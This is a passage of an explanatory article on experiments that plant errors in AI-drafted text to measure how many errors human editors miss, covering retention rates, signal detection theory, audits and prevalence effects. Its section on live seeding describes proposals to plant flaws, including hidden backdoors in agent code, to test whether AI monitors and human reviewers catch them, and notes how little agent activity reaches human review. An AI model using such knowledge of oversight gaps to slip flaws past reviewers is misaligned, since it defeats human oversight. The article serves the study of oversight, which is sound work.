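# Designing experiments that plant errors in AI drafts to test human editing

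## What an error-seeding experiment measures

An error-seeding experiment tests how well people check AI-drafted text. The experimenter plants errors in a draft, gives it to people to edit, and counts how many of those errors remain in the edited text. People now commonly do this kind of editing at work. Several large health systems in the United States, for example, have clinicians edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The clinician may be the last person to check a reply before the patient reads it.

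A planted error is one the experimenter inserts on purpose, while a natural error is one the AI system or the human writer made unprompted. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

### The basic design

1. Choose a writing task that comes with source material. Take a letter to a patient after a clinic visit, which a nurse writes from the visit notes. Without the notes, neither the nurse nor the experimenter could know whether "come back in six weeks" is right.
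2. Make a draft. Usually an AI system writes it from the source. The experimenter then checks it line by line and repairs any natural errors, which gives a clean draft.
3. Plant the errors, and write each one on a list with its place, its wrong wording and the correct wording. Researchers can do this by hand or by machine: *ReXErr* (2024), for instance, is a method for generating realistic errors in chest X-ray reports.
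4. Give people the draft and the source, and ask them to edit as they would at work.
5. Score each final text against the list.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran a small experiment close to this pattern. They used GPT-4 to write simulated AI drafts for 20 chest CT scans and to insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. Three readers (one board-certified radiologist and two residents) viewed the scans and edited either these drafts or a standard template that describes a normal scan. An independent radiologist then found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with the AI draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 59 reports.

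Acosta and colleagues do not report the share of planted errors that survived. Their figure of 0.27 may combine planted errors that the readers missed with mistakes the readers made themselves, so it measures the quality of the reports but not how well anyone checked the drafts.

### Why plant errors at all

The alternative is to leave the draft as the AI system wrote it and have an expert look for errors afterwards. The trouble is that experts miss things too. For *RadMatch* (2026), a study of how to grade radiology reports, four board-certified radiologists read reports with planted errors, without knowing the plan. On reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading. Some of the shortfall may be disagreement about what counts as an error. Still, an experimenter who took those radiologists' findings as the answer key would be working from a short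 list. (They rarely erred in the other direction: in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in all.)

Omissions make it harder to count the errors that an editor misses. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that is absent. An expert who scores the final text has the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers over them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them pieces of information that Litvak had deleted, so the reviews alone could not have revealed them.

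A list of planted errors also gives the total needed to calculate what share of errors editors miss. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists used an AI tool to turn articles into short news reels, and an editor reviewed the results. The journalists had left in six major errors, four of which came from the AI. One script had a character talking about "training my own railings", and the journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." These counts include only the errors the journalists missed. Calculating the share of AI errors they missed would also require knowing how many they caught.

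### Why an edit rate is not an error rate

It is much easier to measure how much people changed a draft. A computer can compare the draft with the final text and calculate the edit distance, roughly the number of characters that must change to turn one into the other. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance and message length among the common measures for AI-drafted replies. Hu and colleagues include a trial by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used only 2.6% of the AI drafts with little or no editing. That low figure may reflect diligence, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians corrected errors. A clinician could rewrite the greeting and trim two sentences but leave a wrong dose in place.

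A low edit rate is also hard to interpret. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts. The character count doesn't show whether those abstracts needed less work or their smooth prose hid problems from the editors.

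The best demonstration that people can edit a draft heavily while correcting few errors comes from *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 30 beginners to write audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Some of the AI drafts came from a bare prompt and others from a prompt with professional guidelines. Editors made 664 deletions in the bare-prompt drafts. The researchers classified 549 of these as removing repetition of a neighbouring description, and only 19 as removing something untrue.

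By contrast, editors left the better drafts 93% intact on the researchers' index of wording, timing and delivery. One of these drafts, for an origami video, told the listener to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90. One of the 13 editors corrected it. The correction changes a single number, so on any measure of edit distance that editor's draft looks almost the same as those of the other 12.

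### The retention rate

A retained error is an error in the draft that is still in the final text. The retention rate is the number of retained errors divided by the total number of errors that editors had the chance to correct.

Suppose forty editors receive the same letter to a patient, with three planted errors. The dose reads 50 mg where the notes have 5 mg, the next visit is in six months instead of six weeks, and the directions send the patient to the south entrance instead of the north. Together, the editors have 120 chances to correct an error. If 54 errors remain after editing, the retention rate is 54/120, or 45%.

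Each of the 120 chances ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What it looks like for "six months" | Number, all three errors |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | The letter still has "six months" | 46 |
| Noticed but wrongly fixed | The editor writes "three months" | 8 |
| Corrected | The editor writes "six weeks" | 57 |
| Deleted with its passage | The editor cuts the sentence about the next visit | 9 |

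The 54 retained errors are the 46 untouched ones plus the 8 wrong fixes. Counting wrong fixes as retained makes sense if the concern is the patient, who gets a wrong date either way. But an editor who made a wrong fix did notice that something was off, and telling that editor to be more alert would not help much, so the wrong fixes are worth reporting separately.

It can be hard to tell whether an edit corrects an error. In the study by Do and colleagues, a draft description for a neuroscience video gave the wrong location for a circle drawn on a diagram of a neuron. Two of 15 editors changed the description. One removed the word "center" and the other wrote "center of the yellow body of the neuron", but neither version matches what a professional describer wrote for the same moment. The experimenter needs a rule for such cases before scoring starts.

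The nine deleted errors count as successes in the retention rate, because a letter that omits the date of the next visit no longer contains a wrong one. But if the patient needed that date, the letter is still missing information they need.

The experimenter should log a gap like that as a new error, meaning an error in the final text that was not in the draft. Do and colleagues found editors making more ordinary new errors. One editor changed a line about fritters with chili sauce to say that the fritters could be "served with ketchup", though the video showed only an unidentified red sauce. Editors also make needless changes that alter a correct passage without improving it. These changes take time, and each may introduce another error.

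### What the 45% leaves out

The retention rate does not reflect how severe the retained errors are. It would be 45% if the 54 retained errors were 4 wrong doses, 16 wrong dates and 34 wrong entrances, and also if they were 34 wrong doses, 16 wrong dates and 4 wrong entrances. But in the second case, most of the patients would read instructions to take ten times their dose.

The rate also excludes errors that editors introduce. If the same 40 editors removed 66 planted errors and added 30 of their own, the rate would still be 45%.

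It also doesn't include time, which is often the reason for using a draft. In the radiology experiment, the median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI draft. An employer deciding whether a saving like that justifies a few more retained errors would want to know both the time saved and the number of errors retained.

The 45% figure also has no comparison group. The same 40 people might have made more or fewer mistakes writing the letter straight from the notes, and finding out requires a from-scratch arm (a group that writes the same document with no AI draft).

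### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who changes every sentence in a letter will touch every planted error. To tell that person from a good editor, the experimenter also has to check what each did to the correct passages.

Psychologists' standard tool for this is signal detection theory, which they developed to study the senses. *Beyond detection rate* gives a short primer. An observer repeatedly decides whether a signal is present. Saying yes is a hit if the signal is there and a false alarm if it is not, while saying no is a miss in the first case and a correct rejection in the second. In editing, the signal is an error, so changing a wrong passage is a hit and changing a correct one is a false alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight,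 also treats monitoring as a signal detection task.

The theory separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong passages from right ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before changing a passage. Imagine two reviewers with the same document of 100 passages, 20 wrong and 80 correct:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
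| Reviewer A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Reviewer B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.78 | −0.14 |

If every hit is a proper correction, both reviewers have a retention rate of 30%, but B has also changed 32 passages that were fine.

The last two columns use the formulas from Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. If H stands for the share of wrong passages changed (hits) and F for the share of correct ones changed (false alarms), then d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewer A's d′ is therefore 0.524 + 1.645, or 2.17. A reviewer who changes things readily has a low or negative c.

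Reviewer B is more inclined than A to change passages, and is also worse at telling incorrect passages from correct ones. A reviewer with A's sensitivity who changed 32 correct passages would have caught about 19 of the 20 errors.

A reviewer can catch nearly every planted error and still judge badly by rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. They varied how much detail each recommendation gave about how it had been checked. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors at every level of detail, but the model most affected by the change wrongly rejected between 58% and 96% of the correct recommendations. A score based only on caught errors would have made that model look nearly perfect. The reviewers were all models, so the result doesn't show how people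 would behave. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from better judgment and how much from flagging more passages.

Benk and Miller found evidence that people's criterion can shift without a change in accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than those without AI help. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, the task was a series of yes-or-no word puzzles, which is very different from editing a letter.

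A letter doesn't come divided into separate trials, so the experimenter has to cut it into passages and decide how to score changes of style. An editor who replaces "commence" with "start" has changed a correct passage without suspecting an error. If such changes count as false alarms, editors who are careful about style will seem to suspect errors everywhere. Counting only changes to the facts is probably closer to what signal detection theory requires. The draft also needs to be free of errors before any are planted. Otherwise, an editor who fixes a natural error in a supposedly correct passage will be scored as raising a false alarm.

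### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among clinicians using software that advises them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

Dratsch and colleagues provide the review's clearest experimental estimate. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

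A retention rate by itself is weaker evidence of automation bias. One editor may leave "50 mg" in the letter because the draft looked finished and the notes seemed not worth opening, which would fairly count as automation bias. Another may have opened the notes and misread them. Trust in the draft could raise an editor's criterion, or it could lower sensitivity by making the editor read the notes less closely. The 45% retention rate is compatible with either. Dratsch and colleagues could compare the same radiologists' ratings under right and wrong suggestions, but the 40 editors of the letter saw only a wrong dose, so their results don't allow that comparison.

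## Three views on how to measure the errors editors miss

The letter and its forty editors are invented. To measure a real retention rate, a researcher must first choose where the errors will come from, and researchers disagree about the best source. Some plant errors in a controlled study. Others audit finished work for the AI system's own errors. A third option, live seeding, is to plant errors in people's real work, with a safeguard that stops the errors from reaching anyone.

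### Planting errors in a controlled study

One of the clearest arguments for planting errors comes from a software study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained AI "critics" at OpenAI to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors, often the same ones, then rated the critics' comments.

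McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not using the code as ChatGPT wrote it. Style influences raters, so a well-written critique may score better than it deserves. Raters may be unable to check an obscure claim about a bug. They may also fail to notice a serious bug that the critique missed. And many answers contain no serious bug, so the researchers learn little from rating them. When the bug is already known, the rater mainly has to decide whether the critique found it, and raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. Anyone who scores an edited letter faces much the same problems.

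Researchers can collect natural errors that somebody has already found. McAleese and colleagues also did this, using a second test set of bugs that human raters had caught in ChatGPT's code. These bugs were typically easier for people to spot than the planted ones, as one would expect, since a person had already spotted them. Such a collection leaves out the errors that everyone missed, which are the ones a study of retained errors most needs.

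Natural errors are also hard to collect in quantity. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of buggy programs for testing AI systems, uses planted bugs because researchers often can't tell which code an AI wrote and can't get access to it. Even with access, serious errors may be rare. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error, a study would need about 1,600 edited drafts to give editors 80 chances to correct one. With planted errors, 20 people who each edit text containing four errors would provide the same 80 chances.

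Planting also lets researchers give everyone the same errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests ways to make people think before they accept an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. The researchers fixed the plans and drafts for five tasks in advance. Three tasks contained exactly one planted error each, and two contained none. Participants therefore could not differ in how many errors they corrected because some had easier drafts.

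This much control lets a researcher change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Accuracy was worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. This would be hard to show from records of real work, where advice from an AI differs from a colleague's in much more than its label.

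The drawback of planted errors is that they are artificial. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between their planted bugs and natural AI errors a key limitation. The planted bugs were more severe on average than those raters had caught. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which reports an experiment with planted misinformation, makes a similar concession about natural hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up).

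### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a study similar to the letter example. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each physician read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them.

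Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

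Biro and colleagues classed the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

For each erroneous draft, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not properly address the error. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, or about 53 of the group's 80 chances to catch an error. Only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, and one physician corrected all four errors.

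Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft without edits. Another four to eight edited each draft but left the error in. A count of edited drafts would have classed them as careful.

Of the 20 physicians, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced mental workload. Fewer called them empathetic (75%), safe to use (75%) or accurate (70%). Since only one physician had corrected everything, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient something wrong. This is a good argument for using drafts with known errors, because a survey alone would have made the drafts look fine.

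But the study had no group that wrote from scratch, so it can't show how much the drafts contributed to the misses. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without an AI draft.

Four errors are also very few. Each was a different mistake in a different message, so a comparison of omissions with inaccuracies would rest on a couple of examples of each. The figures for single errors are rough too, since 13 misses among 20 readers are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%. Another four errors could easily give an average different from 66.6%.

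Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but every physician saw the same 4 bad drafts in 18. Testing the idea would require a second group who saw a different proportion of bad drafts.

### Auditing the finished work

People who prefer to study natural errors object that tests like this don't resemble real work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain that much of the research on oversight consists of "controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks". They interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the result. An experiment that hands people a finished draft covers only the review. The developers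 also aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A participant who has set aside an hour for 18 drafts has less need to choose what to check than someone with a full day's work.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on what it means for AI to save time, contains the most detailed proposal for an audit. Lijo imagines two analysts who get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks better if only time is measured, but whoever later finds the two wrong figures will have to deal with them.

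Lijo's remedy is to let some people work with the tool and others without it, and then have an independent auditor examine all the finished documents without knowing which are which. A defect is anything the person who commissioned the work would send back. The audit gives the number of excess defects:

δ = (share of documents with a defect, with AI) − (share with a defect, without AI)

If δ is positive and the tool saves time, dividing the minutes saved per task by δ gives the break-even time per extra defect. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. Then 18 / 0.03 = 600, so the tool saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The retention rate can't be used for this calculation because it has no comparison group.

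An organisation can also keep a running record. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, how severe its defects were, and whether they were found during review, after review but before use, or after use. Defects found after a human review are errors the reviewer missed.

Studying real work gives researchers a realistic error rate and far more text than a laboratory can. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, covers only the errors that respondents noticed. Of the 141 respondents who were using AI to write up consultations, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors insignificant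 or minor.

One disadvantage is that editors don't all face the same errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated check of 1,570 AI-drafted replies. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, while the 1,438 they discarded contained 0.69. Clinicians seem to have avoided many of the worst drafts before doing any editing, although some subtle errors, such as failing to escalate a patient's care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. If an audit of the sent messages found few errors, it wouldn't be clear whether the clinicians were good at correcting drafts or good at choosing them, which would matter to someone who wants to train clinicians.

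The other disadvantage is that auditors miss errors too, as the radiologists in *RadMatch* did. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 real AI-written notes for omissions, hallucinations and other errors, and graded how much harm each could do. McAleese and colleagues have some evidence of how much this kind of review misses. They had people recheck answers that one human rater had called "flawless". A second rater working alone marked the answer down heavily in 6% of cases, while raters given an AI critique did so in 24%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, but they suggest that unaided auditors overlook a fair amount.

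Missed defects make the tool look better than it is. If Lijo's auditor finds only 80% of the defective documents in each group, the measured difference shrinks from three extra defects per hundred to 2.4, and the break-even point rises from 600 minutes per defect to 750. The audit would still correctly show that the AI group made more errors, as long as the auditor misses the same share in both groups. That assumption is doubtful if AI drafts read more smoothly or if their errors are more often omissions.

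### Seeding errors in live work

An employer who plants known errors in the ordinary queue can check editors' work against a list of correct answers while they handle their real workload. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing uses of this method in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are watching. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are hidden from them, alongside samples from real patients.

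Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, want AI companies to test the people who review AI agents' work. A company would plant flaws in its agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers caught. This would test whether flaws reach a human reviewer at all, which most laboratory studies leave out. They estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so even a reviewer who catches every error in the laboratory might never see the flaw.

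Seeding may also keep reviewers in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends exposing reviewers to seeded faults "so that checking is exercised", and tracking their catch rate over time. It also suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If the machine makes errors and the reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer is not really reviewing. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for making sure that human review is meaningful.

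A seeded error could get through the safeguard and cause a patient to take the wrong dose. Consent is also a problem, because employees can't consent to the test without learning that some errors are planted. Pistillo and colleagues accept that seeded tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They also report that nobody has yet published a comparable test of human reviewers at AI companies, so the case for live seeding there relies on precedent from other kinds of work.

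Seeding also changes the work it measures. If a tool makes an error in 1% of drafts and the employer adds errors to another 2%, reviewers encounter errors three times as often as before. This is acceptable if the employer plans to seed permanently, since the added errors are then part of the job. But the result may not apply to a workplace that doesn't seed.

### Where the views part

Five disagreements run through all this, and evidence could help to settle each of them.

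1. How many errors should editors meet? Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts. That is within the range many British general practitioners report for AI notes, though about half of those doctors describe the errors they find as minor. If editors miss the same share of errors when errors are rare as when they are common, researchers can plant plenty and save money, which favours controlled studies. If the share missed climbs as errors become rarer, such studies will make editors look better than they are. The better evidence would then come from audits, or from live seeding at a very low rate.

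2. What kind of errors should they be? The useful test would compare planted and natural errors of the same type and severity. Similar miss rates would remove the main objection to planting. If editors miss many more of the natural errors, an audit is the safer guide, even with an imperfect auditor. Live seeding wouldn't escape the problem, because its errors are planted too.

3. Should editors know that there are planted errors? If a warning makes little difference, both controlled studies and live seeding can be open about what they are doing, and the problem of consent mostly goes away. A large effect would favour audits of ordinary work, where nobody has a reason to look for traps. Lijo found a large effect of a related kind in an AI reviewer. When the instructions put the drafter's error rate at a tenth of its true level, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared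 with none when it had the true rate. People may react less strongly, or differently.

4. What should researchers compare editing with? If people writing from scratch make about as many serious errors as editors leave in, a high retention rate is a poor reason to give up the drafts, and Lijo's two-group audit is the right design. If people rarely make such errors unaided, the retention rate tells an employer most of what matters, and a controlled study can supply it. A controlled study can add a from-scratch arm, but a list of planted errors is no use for scoring text that never contained them, so the auditor has to come back in. Live seeding has no from-scratch arm unless the employer takes the tool away from some of the staff.

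5. Do the results carry over to real work? Someone would have to measure the same people in both settings. If those who miss the most in a controlled study also miss the most at work, and by a similar margin, there is little reason to run the risks of live seeding. If the laboratory figures are too low, or put people in the wrong order, employers will need evidence from the workplace. Live seeding would be the stronger choice where they need to know what share of errors their reviewers miss, and an audit would do where the number of errors that get out is enough.

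## How many errors to plant

A researcher with 40 editors can collect more data on how each one handles errors by planting more of them. But drafts at work are mostly fine, and editors who keep finding mistakes may start to read differently, so planting many errors makes the experiment less realistic.

### Prevalence and density

Prevalence is the share of drafts that contain at least one error, and density is the number of errors in each of those drafts. Suppose an editor gets 60 drafts with 12 planted errors. If 12 drafts have one error each, prevalence is 20% and density is 1. If three drafts have four errors each, prevalence is 5% and density is 4. Either way, the editor has 12 chances to correct an error.

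Published studies differ a lot in prevalence (the share of drafts with errors) and density (the number of errors in each of those drafts). Biro and colleagues put errors in 4 of 18 drafts, while Acosta and colleagues put one to three errors in half of theirs. In the invented letter to a patient, prevalence is 100% and density is 3.

Planting many errors in each draft (a high density) is the easier way to give editors more chances to catch errors, but errors in the same draft can affect one another. An editor who finds a wrong dose may reread the whole letter. Or the editor may feel that the job is done, as happens in visual search, where people who have found one target are more likely to miss a second. Planting errors in a large share of drafts (a high prevalence) affects what editors expect of the next draft before they read it.

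### What extra errors buy

Three times as many errors don't give three times as much information, because a careless editor who misses the wrong dose will probably miss the wrong date too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of errors per editor, and r is the within-person correlation, which is 0 if missing one error tells us nothing about whether the same editor misses another and 1 if each editor misses all of them or none. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. With r at 0.2 and a retention rate of 45%:

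| Editors | Errors each | Observations | Design effect | Worth | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 1.6 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 40 | 12 | 480 | 3.2 | 150 | ±8 points |
| 120 | 4 | 480 | 1.6 | 300 | ±6 points |

If the correlation between an editor's results on different errors is 0.2, tripling the errors per editor from 4 to 12 adds only 50% more information, while tripling the number of editors triples it. At that correlation, 40 editors can never provide more information than 40 / 0.2 = 200 independent observations, however many errors each editor sees.

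The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If r were 0.05, 40 editors with 12 errors each would provide about as much information as 310 independent observations, and planting more errors would add much more information than it does at 0.2. A small pilot study could give a rough estimate of r.

Ignoring the correlation between a worker's tasks makes results look more certain than they are. Lijo simulated a study in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each and the effect of an AI tool varied by worker. When the calculation treated the tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

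Planting errors at a realistic rate can require an impractical number of reviews. If 2% of drafts contain a single error and the rest contain none, 100 chances to correct an error require 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 reviews. Split among 40 editors, that is 125 drafts each, or more than six hours per person at three minutes a draft, and each editor would see an average of 2.5 errors. At 20% prevalence, the same 100 chances take 500 reviews, or under 40 minutes per person.

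Putting five errors in each bad draft would cut the 5,000 reviews to 1,000 while keeping prevalence at 2%. But the study would then test how well editors catch rare drafts with five errors, which may be much easier to spot than rare drafts with one.

### Errors are a sample too

The design effect accounts for the editors being a sample of all the people who might do the job, but not for the errors being a sample too. If 40 editors all see the same four errors, and one happens to be glaring, the retention rate will be low whoever the editors are.

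The psychologist Herbert Clark made this objection in 1973 to language experiments in which researchers tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. The usual statistical tests treated those words as if they were the whole language. Clark proposed treating them as a random sample, and the same remedy applies to planted errors.

To see how much this matters, suppose the average retention rate is 45%, but errors differ in difficulty, so that their individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The uncertainty in the average then has three parts:

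(standard error)² = editor variance / number of editors + error variance / number of different errors + leftover variance / number of observations

With the same correlation of 0.2 between one editor's results, 40 editors who all see the same four errors give:

0.0495/40 + 0.04/4 + 0.158/160 = 0.0122

The standard error is therefore about 11 points, and the margin of error is about ±22 rather than the ±10 in the table. Nearly all of this error comes from the middle term. With 4,000 editors and the same four errors, the margin would still be about ±20. With the original 40 editors, it falls to ±11 if the researcher prepares 40 different errors and gives each editor four of them, which requires no extra editing.

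How much errors differ has to be measured. When Lijo limited how many figures an AI reviewer could look up, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors that swapped one company's figure for another's, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. In the study by Biro and colleagues, participants missed each of the four errors 65% to 75% of the time, but four errors are too few to estimate the middle term reliably.

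A researcher who cares about one specific error, such as a tenfold overdose, can plant only that error and report the result for it. But a handful of errors is too few to support a general claim about how often people miss AI mistakes.

### People miss rare things more often

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is the main reason to keep planted errors rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest prevalence, they were also much quicker to decide that there was no tool.

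*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis that found an even wider gap in Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Expertise doesn't seem to eliminate the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

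Kunar, Rich and Wolfe mention that the misses could happen because observers give up the search too early, shift their criterion, or make a wrong response. The last seems unlikely to matter in editing, which doesn't involve pressing the same key hundreds of times. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared prevalences of 10% and 50% in 60 people and argues that lapses of attention are the main cause. If this is right, a 20-minute editing session could understate the problem even at a realistic prevalence, because people have had little time for their minds to wander.

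The best-supported finding is that observers adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, meaning they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 30% or less and one near 50%. The shift in criterion was large, at 1.80 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 1.80 may be an overestimate, since small studies tended to report bigger shifts than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

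Reviewer A from the signal detection example had a criterion of 0.56, missed 30% of the errors and changed 5% of the correct passages. If rarer errors raised A's criterion to 1.0 without changing A's sensitivity, A would miss 47% of the errors and change 2% of the correct passages. So if editing works like visual search, a study with many planted errors could measure sensitivity quite well but give a retention rate far too low for an ordinary office.

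Editing may not work like visual search. An observer can spot a tool just by looking at a photograph, but an editor has to compare "six months" with the notes to see that it's wrong. Feedback is a bigger reason for doubt. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger criterion shift in studies where observers were told after every trial whether they were right. They also describe experiments on matching faces and spotting road hazards in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they got feedback. Someone who edits letters to patients usually gets no such feedback, or gets it weeks later when a patient complains.

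Without feedback, making errors rarer may lead to more false alarms rather than more misses. When people sort ambiguous items one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they tend to expand that category to include more items. An editor who sees few real errors might likewise begin to treat clumsy wording as an error.

A practice session full of errors, with the answers at the end, could spoil an otherwise realistic study by making editors catch more errors and flag more correct text than they normally would. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

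Prevalence also matters for each type of error, not only overall. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when experiments mix common and rare targets, people miss more of the rare ones. If a study plants 11 wrong dates and one omission, editors may miss the omission partly because they have got used to looking for dates.

### Complacency

Research on automation suggests a different danger, that people monitor a system less well when its reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people through four half-hour sessions in a flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high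 every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures, an effect the researchers called complacency.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail from a closely related experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which the system caught either 14 or 9, leaving 2 or 7 for the person. People whose system alternated between these two levels soon caught over 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while those whose system stayed at one level caught far fewer. In the
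 latter group, the share caught did not differ significantly between people left 2 malfunctions and people left 7.

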